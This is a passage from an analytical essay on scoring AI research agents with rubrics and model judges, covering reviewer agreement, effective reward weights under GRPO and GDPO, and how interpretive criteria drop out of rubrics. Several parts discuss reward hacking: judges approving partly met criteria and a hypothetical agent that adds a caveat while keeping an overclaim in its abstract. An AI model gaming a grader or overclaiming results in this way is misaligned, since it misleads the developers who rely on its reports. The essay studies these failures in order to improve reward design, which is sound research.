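In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers. But they rated the correct AI criticisms as more significant, at an average of 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human reviewer's. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI reviewers mainly looked for what is easy to check, because their criticisms would then be accurate but minor.

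The instructions may explain much of this. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points and had to leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers had no limit and raised 8.8 points on average. The AI reviewers also had to put validity and conclusions ahead of statistics and clarity.

The scientists' comments suggest that the AI reviewers had trouble judging how much a fault mattered. The most common complaint, made 54 times, was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. The scientists praised them most for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments) and for inspecting the code (28). One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read the code. The scientist admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes too long, which fits the suspicion that human reviewers skip checkable parts when checking is slow.

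Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. When Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from two reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, compared with 20.9% of pairs from AI reviewers. This small overlap doesn't mean the human reviewers would disagree if asked about the same point. The scientists who rated these criticisms mostly agreed on whether they were correct.

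### Model judges on narrower questions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges agree with people about individual rubric criteria. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, includes 1,615 cases in which a judge decides whether an AI-written research report meets one criterion, and another 843 cases about coding. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases (kappa 0.81), and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

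The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50. The last row leaves out one small, old model that did little better than guessing.

| Judge | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
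| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| Average of 17 models | 93.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

On average, the models did best on format and worst on logic, which covers chains of reasoning, causal relations and implicit conditions. GPT-5.4's error rate was twice as high on logic as on numbers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on logic than on numbers, as did three other models, so not all model judges share this weakness. Gemini's overall score of 94.7 was about the same as the human labellers', whose individual labels scored 94.5 on average when compared with the final labels.

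These questions about logic are easier than judging what a result means. Peng and colleagues had already removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or that nobody could verify from the material, and the judge only had to decide whether the report covered what the criterion described. For example, it might have to check that a report explains why a treatment failed, but not whether the explanation is right. The small gap between numbers and logic therefore shows how well graders can agree once someone has made an interpretive question specific.

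### Scores for proposals and published papers

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of research proposals by computer science students, which university instructors graded on less specific criteria. Two instructors independently scored each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria. The first column of figures below shows raw agreement, with partial credit for close scores. The second shows Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance.

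| Part of the proposal | Raw agreement, weighted | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Form and structure | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Schedule | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Metadata | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Bibliography | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Approach | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Motivation | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Methodology | 0.62 | 0.18 |

In the first column, agreement is highest for form and lowest for methodology, which fits the premise well. The second column doesn't fit it, because alpha is higher for methodology than for metadata or language. Like kappa, alpha drops when nearly every proposal gets the same score, and on several criteria more than 90% of proposals did. Zyska and colleagues consider raw agreement more informative in those cases. But if almost every student gets full marks for form, graders agree about it partly because the criterion is easy to meet.

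Medical researchers had the same problem in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026). Three experts answered questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. At least two of them gave the same answer to 92.3% of the multiple-choice questions, but alpha was only 0.34. If three people chose answers at random, at least two would agree 78% of the time with three options and every time with two.

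These experts also rated each paper as a whole, and they agreed more about the strength of its evidence than about its reliability. This is the reverse of what the third premise predicts, since the questions before the reliability rating covered checkable things like contradictions, references and signs of data manipulation. The study can't compare agreement on these ratings with agreement on purely factual questions, because the researchers assumed that one person was enough to answer those. That assumption takes for granted the agreement that the premise is about.

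Raw agreement figures mostly support the premise that graders agree more about checkable items than about interpretation. Chance-corrected figures support it much less consistently, and some of the difference in raw agreement comes from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

### Careless reading, vague criteria and differences of view

Suppose three graders score the agent's report on the 3-point gain. Two say its claims don't fit the evidence, and the third says they do. The third grader may have missed that the agent ran everything only once, or may have noticed but thought the criterion covered only whether the text matches the table. The grader may also have understood everything and still consider "improves reasoning" acceptable shorthand for a better score on a mathematics contest. The mark is the same whether the cause is careless reading, a vague criterion or a legitimate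 difference of view.

Graders can disagree even when they read carefully. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts choose the better of two AI-written reports for each of 5,651 pairs. The experts had to read both reports in full before comparing them, and the organisers flagged any choice made in under three minutes. Two experts made the same choice only 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

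The researchers had chosen pairs of good reports, so many of the choices must have been close. The experts also had to consider how well each report answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. These qualities had no fixed weights, so two experts could agree about every quality of both reports and still prefer different ones. Agreement was higher for reports on law (a kappa of 0.50) and science (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Lv and colleagues attribute this to some subjects being more verifiable than others, but they compared topics, not parts of a report.

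Vague criteria can make graders give different scores even when they see the same fault. One of the student proposals described broad goals for using AI in cancer research. One instructor gave it 1 out of 2 for stating a clear research question, and another gave it 0. Both had noticed that the question was missing or unclear, so they disagreed only about how many marks to deduct. Llama 3.3, one of the models that scored the same proposal, gave it 2 and described the research question as clearly formulated, which looks much more like a reading error. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the graders disagreed about the deduction or one of them had misread the proposal.

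Leading model judges also seem to apply different standards. Peng and colleagues found that some judges accepted partial fulfilment of a criterion, while others added requirements it didn't contain. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged research reports, the sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16% on average.

An exchange in Kim and colleagues' study comes closer to a legitimate difference of view. An AI reviewer objected that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this objection agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because CERN researchers keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. A reader who thinks all science should be reproducible by outsiders could accept those facts and still side with the AI reviewer.

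Researchers could separate the three causes with follow-up tests. A grader who scores the same report again a month later will probably catch some careless mistakes, and may concede others after seeing a colleague's reasons. If the criterion was vague, clearer wording should bring graders closer together. If they still disagree after that, they probably hold different views. None of these studies ran all the tests. Peng and colleagues did settle the disputed labels by rechecking the evidence, as one would expect for criteria chosen because they have definite answers.

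The cause of disagreement between graders matters to anyone who trains an AI system on their scores. Averaging over more graders cancels out careless mistakes, but when graders hold different views, the average may match nobody's opinion. A designer who drops every criterion with low agreement would lose those on which graders legitimately differ as well as those that are vaguely worded.

### When graders agree and are wrong

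High agreement doesn't show that a score is valid. In the experiment with the invented migraine trial, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the conclusions were unsupported. Two reviewers drawn at random from that experiment and working independently would agree on whether the conclusions were supported 56% of the time, and both would be wrong in about four-fifths of those cases.

The problem can be worse for checkable faults. Volunteers who searched a trial report's tables and figures for discrepancies missed about 95% of them. If every volunteer had the same chance of missing each discrepancy, independently of the others, two volunteers would agree about a given discrepancy roughly 90% of the time, almost always because both missed it. AC1 would be about 0.9 and kappa would be 0. Graders can therefore agree about numbers because none of them checked, and a high AC1 doesn't rule this out.

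Agreement between reviewers was also a poor guide to correctness in Kim and colleagues' study. The scientists judged 84.4% of AI criticisms correct when a human reviewer had made the same point and 81.8% when none had, a difference that could be due to chance. They were somewhat more likely to judge an AI criticism highly significant when a human reviewer had also made it (63.5% against 57.6%).

Agreement among several AI reviewers is even harder to interpret because they tend to raise the same points. If three of them approve the agent's report, they may have examined the conclusion and found it sound, or they may have checked only the table and not how many times the agent ran the test. To find out which, someone has to test the reviewers on a report whose faults are already known, or rerun the experiment.

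## How equal weights on paper become unequal weights in the reward

A designer who worries that graders neglect interpretation might give it half the marks, but that doesn't guarantee it half the influence on the ranking. If a grader gives every report 6 out of 10 for interpretation, the ranking depends entirely on the other half of the marks.

### Calculating effective weights

Suppose a report's total score is

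*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub>,

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is its score on component *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that component's nominal weight. The effective weight of the component is

*w*<sub>i</sub> · Cov(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *S*) / Var(*S*).

The variance, Var(*S*), measures how much total scores differ between reports, and the covariance measures how much a component's scores rise and fall with the total. Effective weights add up to 1. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, uses the same kind of formula for exams that combine multiple-choice and written questions.

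Take a rubric with a nominal weight of 0.5 for the checkable component and 0.5 for the interpretive one. Scores on the checkable component have a standard deviation of 0.30 between reports, scores on the interpretive one have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the two are uncorrelated. Then

Var(*S*) = 0.5² × 0.30² + 0.5² × 0.10² = 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.025,

so the effective weights are 90% and 10%. Checkable scores vary three times as much, and squaring turns this into a ratio of nine to one.

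If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because careful agents do both things well, the effective weights would be 81% and 19%. The formula splits the components' shared variation equally between them, which is partly a convention. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguous only when the components are uncorrelated.

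For a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of reports that meet it. Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0 and "optional" ones 0.3. If only 2% of reports met an essential criterion, such as not overclaiming, its weight times its standard deviation would be 1.0 × 0.14 = 0.14. For an optional criterion that half the reports met, the product would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so it would have slightly more influence.

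Nominal and effective weights can also be close. In Brennan's illustrative exam, multiple-choice questions carry 60% of the marks and account for 58% of the real differences between students, while written questions carry 40% and account for 42%. Whether a research rubric behaves like this exam or like the invented example depends on how much its scores vary, which its designer can measure before training.

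### Real differences and noise

Some of the variation in scores is noise, such as differences between strict and lenient graders. A component's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between reports. Suppose it is 0.9 for the checkable component and 0.4 for the interpretive one, since some studies found that graders agree less on interpretive questions. Real differences in the checkable component then account for 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the variance in the total, and real differences in interpretation account for 0.4 × 10% = 4%. The other 15% is noise.

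Written questions add more noise in Brennan's exam too. They account for 42% of the real differences but 68% of the error variance.

### What a training step rewards

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same task. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually apply it to several rewards at once. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a total score. The algorithm calculates an answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

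If every report in a group has the same score *c* on a component, the term *w*<sub>i</sub>*c* appears in every total and in the average, so subtracting the average removes it. That component then contributes nothing to the update, whatever its nominal weight.

The rubric for the agent's report on the 3-point gain has three checkable criteria worth 1 point each and two interpretive criteria worth 2 points each. Suppose the agent writes four reports that all fail both interpretive criteria.

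| Report | Checkable criteria met | Score if the judge sees both interpretive faults | Score if the judge sees neither | Advantage in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3/7 | 7/7 | +1.22 |
| B | 2 | 2/7 | 6/7 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2/7 | 6/7 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1/7 | 5/7 | −1.22 |

The update would be exactly the same whether the judge caught every overclaim or missed them all, so interpretation has an effective weight of zero despite having 4/7 of the nominal weight.

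This changes once one report differs. If report D claimed only what its evidence supports, and the judge detected this, D would gain 2 points and tie with report A for the best score. Both would have an advantage of +0.87, although A overclaims and D has two checkable faults. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between answers with the same total score, however the points are distributed.

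Despite the effective weights of 90% and 10%, raising either component's score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the total. Interpretation has less effect on training because the agent's reports seldom vary much in it, which leaves few better examples to reinforce. Because advantages depend on standard deviations rather than variances, the components' typical contributions to an advantage are 0.95 and 0.32, a ratio of three to one.

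Effective weights can also shift during training. Once the agent gets most of the checkable parts right, its reports will differ less on those parts. If the standard deviation of the checkable scores fell from 0.30 to 0.05, interpretation would have an effective weight of 80%. This suggests an agent might learn the checkable parts first and interpretation later. But it can't learn interpretation if its reports all share the same fault, or if the judge doesn't notice when one report avoids it.

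### Putting components on the same scale

Developers have run into this problem in other kinds of training. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes adding two rewards for a reasoning model, one based on the model's confidence and the other on how well its answers agreed with one another. The confidence reward had a larger scale, and its effect on the updates was about ten times as strong as that of the agreement reward.

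Liu and colleagues' solution, GDPO, subtracts each component's average and divides by its standard deviation before applying the weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on models that turn written music into programs, uses GDPO because high-variance components can otherwise dominate despite the intended weights. In the invented example, GDPO would give both components an effective weight of 50%.

This still doesn't help when all the reports score alike on a component, and it can magnify noise. If a judge fails 15 of 16 reports on interpretation and mistakenly passes the other, that report gets an advantage of 3.75 on that component.

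Putting two rewards on the same scale also doesn't make the tasks equally easy to learn. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Keeping answers short was the easier task. When they cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers to AIME problems changed by about 1 percentage point or less, whether they trained with GRPO or GDPO. The effect of the length reward clearly weakened only when they cut its weight to 0.25.

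With GDPO, a model reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME when it was rewarded for a short answer only if the answer was also correct, compared with 53.1% when it got the length reward regardless. A developer could similarly reward an accurate table only if the conclusion follows from it. But the whole reward would then depend on a judgment that may be mostly noise, whereas the math answers could be checked against a key.

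### What more graders can fix

Averaging the scores of several graders reduces noise. If one grader's scores have a reliability of *ρ*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* graders as

*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For *ρ* = 0.4 and three graders, this is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Matching the checkable component's 0.9 would take 14 graders.

Adding graders does not by itself give interpretation more influence. Averaging removes noise from the interpretive scores, so they vary less and their effective weight falls from 10% to about 6%. Real differences in interpretation still account for only about 4% of the variance in the total. Extra graders help much more if the designer also raises the nominal weight of interpretation or puts both components on the same scale.

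| Scheme | Real differences in checkable component | Real differences in interpretation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal nominal weights, one grader | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Equal nominal weights, three graders for interpretation | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| Equal effective weights, one grader | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Equal effective weights, three graders for interpretation | 45% | 33% | 22% |

The formula assumes that graders make independent errors. If none of them notices that the agent ran its test only once, averaging their scores won't correct the mistake. Shared errors can even make graders look more reliable, because they make the graders' scores more correlated. Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* explains that a combined score is more reliable when its parts are more correlated.

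If half of the noise in the interpretive scores came from errors that all graders share, any two graders' scores would have a correlation of 0.7, and the formula would predict a reliability of 0.88 for three graders. But real differences would make up only 50% of the variance in their average, and adding more graders could not raise this above 57%.

It isn't clear to what extent model judges make the same errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge and a strong one with a panel of three leading models. The weak judge wrongly approved about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as approving an answer that met only part of a criterion. They may still have made those mistakes on different answers. In Peng and colleagues' test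 of judges on research reports, three leading models mostly made errors on different cases, and averaging their scores should reduce the errors they don't share.

### How reviewers weigh grant applications

Human reviewers who give an overall score without a formula also weight its parts, though nobody states the weights. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asks grant reviewers for such a score. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) estimates how much each of five criteria mattered in 71,651 applications from 2010 to 2013.

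Reviewers scored each criterion from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. They also gave the project an overall score for its likely impact, and NIH averaged these overall scores and multiplied the result by 10. The first column of figures shows how much the overall score changed when one criterion score changed by one point and the other four stayed the same. The last column gives the range of the middle half of the scores.

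| Criterion | Change in overall score per point | Correlation with overall score | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 7.6 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Significance | 3.4 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| Innovation | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| Investigators | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | −0.2 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Each point on approach, which covers the methods, had more than twice the effect on the overall score as a point on significance, and approach scores also varied more. If the first column is used as weights, approach accounts for about two-thirds of the variation that the criteria explain, and significance for about a fifth. This is a rough estimate because the published standard deviations include applications that never received an overall score.

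A criterion needs more than a wide spread of scores to influence the overall score. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* examines applications for a grant for early-career researchers. Scores for the research plan and the career development plan varied equally, but the research plan had the strongest correlation with the overall score, at 0.78.

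### Why the regression doesn't prove bias

These results fit the premise that scores depend more on the components that are easy to check, but they don't show that reviewers weigh those components wrongly. Applications may differ more in their methods than in their importance, since few people apply for a large grant to study something trivial. A badly designed study may also have little impact however important its question is, so a reviewer could reasonably give the approach a lot of weight.

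Approach also includes parts that can't simply be checked. Under this heading, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* lists plans for interpreting results and whether results from studies of people or animals will generalise. Reviewers are also judging a plan, so they have no results to compare with a log.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. A reviewer who dislikes an application may decide on a poor overall score and then mark down the approach, where specific faults are easiest to name. Scores on the five criteria correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.75, which could be because a general impression influences all of them. Eblen and colleagues' explanation is that good applicants tend to do everything well.

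The regression can't rule out bias either, because the criterion scores may be biased. *NIH peer review* reports that criterion scores fully account for racial disparities in overall scores. A disparity that arises when reviewers score the criteria wouldn't show up in the weights.

NIH has since changed the criteria for applications due on or after January 25, 2025. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and another for rigor and feasibility. They judge expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. The overall score is still the reviewer's own judgment, but NIH's *Reviewer Guide* describes importance as the main factor in that score.

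Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, a presentation for applicants at Florida State University, goes further and tells them that the overall score can't be better than the score for importance. An application with a 4 for importance and a perfect 1 for rigor could then get no better than a 4. Unlike a weighted sum, this cap would prevent good methods from making up for an unimportant question.

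Repeating Eblen and colleagues' regression on the new scores would show whether reviewers follow the guidance. This may become harder for outsiders, because FASEB's *Washington Update* describes a 2026 proposal under which NIH would stop releasing overall scores and put applications into three broad categories instead.

### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

People and trained agents also adapt to how they are scored. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect higher-order thinking if the tests measure only basic skills.

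When the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>).

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The ratio *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one.

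Suppose an extra hour of checking numbers is worth 3 and an extra hour of interpretation is worth 4. If each extra hour of checking takes half an hour from interpretation, the best rate of pay for checking is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, a third of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If it takes a whole hour, the best rate is −1, so any pay for checking does harm.

Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-repair contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not. If a job done without care is worth nothing and the contractor can freely shift effort between punctuality and care, the homeowner should pay no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

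A fixed wage works in the economic model because people do some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in training is to leave a component out of the reward, so that training doesn't push the agent toward it and the agent keeps more of its existing habits. A language model has no working hours to divide, but its computing budget and report length are limited. Training experiments are needed to show whether rewarding one component makes the other worse.

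Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating the tasks where possible. One worker would have strong incentives to do the tasks that are easiest to measure, and another would do the rest. A developer could similarly train one agent to run experiments and another to interpret them.

### Whether a noisy component deserves less weight

An obvious objection is that interpretation should count for less because its scores are noisier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this for tasks that don't compete. The best rate of pay for such a task is

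*B*<sub>i</sub> / (1 + *rC*<sub>ii</sub>*σ*<sub>i</sub>²),

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *C*<sub>ii</sub> measures how fast the cost of effort rises, and *σ*<sub>i</sub>² is the noise in measuring the task. More noise means less pay. Raising the weight of interpretation also makes the total score less reliable. In the invented example, moving from equal nominal weights to equal effective weights increases the share of noise from 15% to 35%.

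But a reliable total can still miss much of a report's quality. Suppose that real differences in the two components, each measured in its own standard deviations, contribute equally to a report's true quality. The total that best predicts quality then gives the checkable component an effective weight of 69% and interpretation 31%. Noise therefore justifies giving interpretation less than half the effective weight, but not only 10%.

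The choice of weights hardly matters for ranking finished reports. The total score's correlation with true quality is 0.78 under equal nominal weights, 0.79 under equal effective weights and 0.81 under the best weights. If reports really differ little in interpretation, and those differences matter little to readers, an effective weight of 10% for interpretation may be about right. But the small spread in interpretation marks is misleading if graders give nearly every report a middling mark because they are unsure.

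The objection is weaker for training than for ranking. Random errors tend to cancel during training, so noise mostly slows learning, whereas a student who gets one unlucky mark keeps it. A developer also wants the agent to improve, and a fault that appears in every report may be the most important one to fix, even though it doesn't help rank the reports.

If the components compete for the agent's effort, lowering only the weight of interpretation makes things worse, because it gives the agent even more reason to concentrate on the numbers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder one task is to measure, the less the employer should pay for the tasks that compete with it, even when those tasks can be measured precisely.

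## How splitting a research task into yes-or-no criteria favours checkable ones

A quality left out of the rubric has no weight in the grade. Criteria that require interpretation can drop out at several points between the first draft of a rubric and its use, usually for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

### Where criteria get lost

Suppose an expert cares about twenty qualities in reports like the agent's on the 3-point gain, ten of them checkable and ten interpretive. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to these qualities during the making of a rubric.

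| Step | Checkable criteria left | Interpretive criteria left | Example of an interpretive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert thinks about what makes a report good | 10 | 10 | |
| The expert writes down what is easy to state | 10 | 6 | Whether this was the right experiment to run |
| An editor cuts vague items | 9 | 4 | "Shows insight into why the method works" |
| The team removes items on which graders disagree | 8 | 2 | "Considers the most plausible other explanations" |
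| The team turns every item into a yes-or-no question | 8 | 2 | Credit for a partly justified claim |
| Every item counts the same | 80% of the weight | 20% of the weight | |

The first three cuts each remove between a third and a half of the interpretive criteria but at most about a tenth of the checkable ones, even though none of the steps is aimed at interpretation. Most of the steps also make grading more consistent.

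The eight checkable items might be that the code runs, the table matches the logs, the text matches the table, the citations exist, and the report states the benchmark, the training settings, the baseline and the number of runs. The two interpretive items are that the conclusion follows from the results and that the claims fit the evidence. If the agent's report states that the agent did only one run, it passes the eight checkable items and fails the two interpretive ones, for a score of 0.80. The same report scored 0.43 on the earlier five-item rubric, which gave each interpretive item double weight.

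Checkable items are also easier to split. If the report had a table of twelve numbers, the item about matching the logs could become twelve items, and the share of items about interpretation would fall from 20% to under 10%. The question of whether the claims fit the evidence is harder to split. A designer might replace it with four items that check whether the report states the number of runs, gives a margin of error, lists a limitation and uses words such as "may". The agent could satisfy all four and still claim in the abstract, without enough evidence, that the method "improves reasoning".

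### Items that a judge can check in isolation

Developers take steps like these, though the losses may be smaller than in the table. Peng and colleagues removed only about 6% of their initial criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Removing items with low agreement could do more damage. In Kim and colleagues' study, an interpretive question had the lowest agreement, measured by either raw agreement or kappa.

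Gunjal and colleagues require that a person or model be able to assess each rubric item in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge. But a judge needs specialist knowledge to see that one run on AIME proves little. The rubric's author can supply that knowledge by writing "reports at least ten runs", but only if they foresee the fault.

One of their medical examples, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours, shows how an interpretive question can become checkable. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has one item for recommending about 150 and another for explaining why the first dose should be partial. Whoever wrote the reference answer has already made the difficult decision, so the judge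 only has to check whether a response contains the two statements. An agent doing new research has no reference answer that gives the right conclusion.

### PaperBench: code, execution and results

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, split research tasks much more finely. They asked AI agents to replicate twenty machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. For each paper, they worked with one of its authors on a tree of requirements, and kept dividing each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in under 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total.

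| Type of item | What the judge checks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a requirement correctly | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | A particular step happened when the code ran | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result match | The output reproduces a particular result | 566 | 7% |

These shares are based on the number of items, not their weights. One paper accounts for 1,815 of the execution items, but Starace and colleagues weighted each branch of a tree by its importance relative to its neighbours. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, so a designer can make a branch with a thousand items count as much as one with five. If the ten-item rubric for the agent's report had one branch for checkable items and another for interpretive ones, with equal weights, the report would score 0.50 instead of the 0.80 it gets when every item counts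 equally.

No type of item covers whether the results support the paper's conclusions, could have another explanation, or matter. Result-match items come closest. One of them requires the recorded scores to drop when the agent removes part of the method. This is a conclusion of sorts, but it comes from the paper, and the judge only has to compare the scores.

If the agent's report on the 3-point gain were one of the twenty papers, a second agent could earn full marks by reproducing the table, although the table doesn't support the report's claim. If the second agent used another seed and the gain disappeared, it would lose marks for not matching the result, even though it had found the report's main weakness.

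A replication test can reasonably leave out interpretation, because the papers already contain it. Starace and colleagues chose papers with substantial experiments and excluded position papers and pure theory. They describe the benchmark as a way to understand AI agents' engineering abilities. But they also suggest using it to measure machine-learning research and development under Google DeepMind's safety framework, and research includes deciding what results mean. A high score would be weak evidence that an agent can interpret results. The same criteria would also make a poor reward for an agent meant to write its own papers.

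Rubrics can also leave out checkable items because of cost. Grading one submission with a model judge cost about $66, so Starace and colleagues released a cheaper version of the benchmark, Code-Dev, which keeps only the code-development items and costs about $10 to grade. A judge can also check whether results match, but that requires running the code, which is expensive. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full one. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses only a subset of Code-Dev because the full evaluation takes too much time and computing.

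### Experts who wrote down the implicit requirements

A rubric can include less obvious qualities if its writers set out to include them. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research questions, on subjects from history to business planning. One expert drafted each rubric, a second reviewed it and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, though they weren't necessarily specialists. The project took more than 2,800 hours.

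| Category | Example of a criterion | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | The answer recommends one of two options, as the user asked | Find the recommendation |
| Implicit requirements | An explanation of a treatment mentions side effects | Find the mention |
| Synthesis | A summary of several studies identifies overall trends | Decide whether the trends draw the studies together |
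| References | Sources support the claims attached to them | Compare claims with sources |
| Communication | A post for general readers avoids jargon | Judge how clear the text is |
| Instructions | The answer leaves out a topic that the user excluded | Search for the topic |

Each criterion has its own weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. A category's total weight depends on how many criteria it has and how important they are. Explicit and implicit requirements are the largest categories.

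Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research agents, which scored between 57% and 68% when partly satisfied criteria earned half credit. Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. An overall score would not have shown this, which is good evidence that a detailed rubric can expose a weakness.

The result is hard to interpret because a category with more criteria has more chances to fail. If implicit requirements made up 40% of the criteria and agents failed them at the average rate, those requirements would account for about 40% of failures. Also, most failures on implicit requirements were on optional criteria, which have lower weights, while most failures on synthesis were on mandatory ones.

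Implicit requirements also aren't necessarily interpretive. An expert needs judgment to realise that an explanation of a treatment should cover side effects, but once the rubric includes that requirement, a judge only has to check whether the explanation mentions them. Of the six categories, synthesis is the closest to interpretation as defined here. The study therefore shows that experts can state more of their expectations than the invented table implies, but it provides less evidence about whether judges can tell a sound conclusion from an unsound one.

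Nine experts also marked 303 of the agents' reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their marks with those of three model judges. Implicit requirements had the most disagreements because there were so many of them. Relative to category size, disagreements were slightly more common for references and synthesis. References are largely checkable, so this only weakly supports the idea that agreement is worse on interpretive criteria.

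### What yes-or-no marking gives up

Judges seem much more reliable when criteria are turned into yes-or-no questions, but part of the difference is arithmetic. In the same comparison, model judges matched the experts with an F1 score of 0.72 to 0.76 when there were two possible marks, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third. If the marks were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two marks and 0.33 with three.

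Partial credit can also matter in training. Suppose one version of the agent's report adds "we used a single seed" to its limitations but keeps "improves reasoning" in the abstract. A judge that can give full, half or no credit might give it half for fitting its claims to the evidence, while a strict yes-or-no judge would give it nothing. If every other report in the group also overclaims, the yes-or-no criterion has no effect on the update, whereas half credit would reward the one report that improved. But the agent might learn to add the caveat and leave the overclaim in the abstract.

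A designer can also clarify a vague criterion instead of cutting it. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, agreement on yes-or-no marks rose by 1 to 3 points. Having a model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered agreement by about 20 points. A few well-chosen examples from an expert may save some interpretive criteria, though the gain was small.

### When the rubric is only half of the reward

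Developers often combine the rubric score with other rewards. The reward used to train *DEEPRUBRIC*'s research agent is

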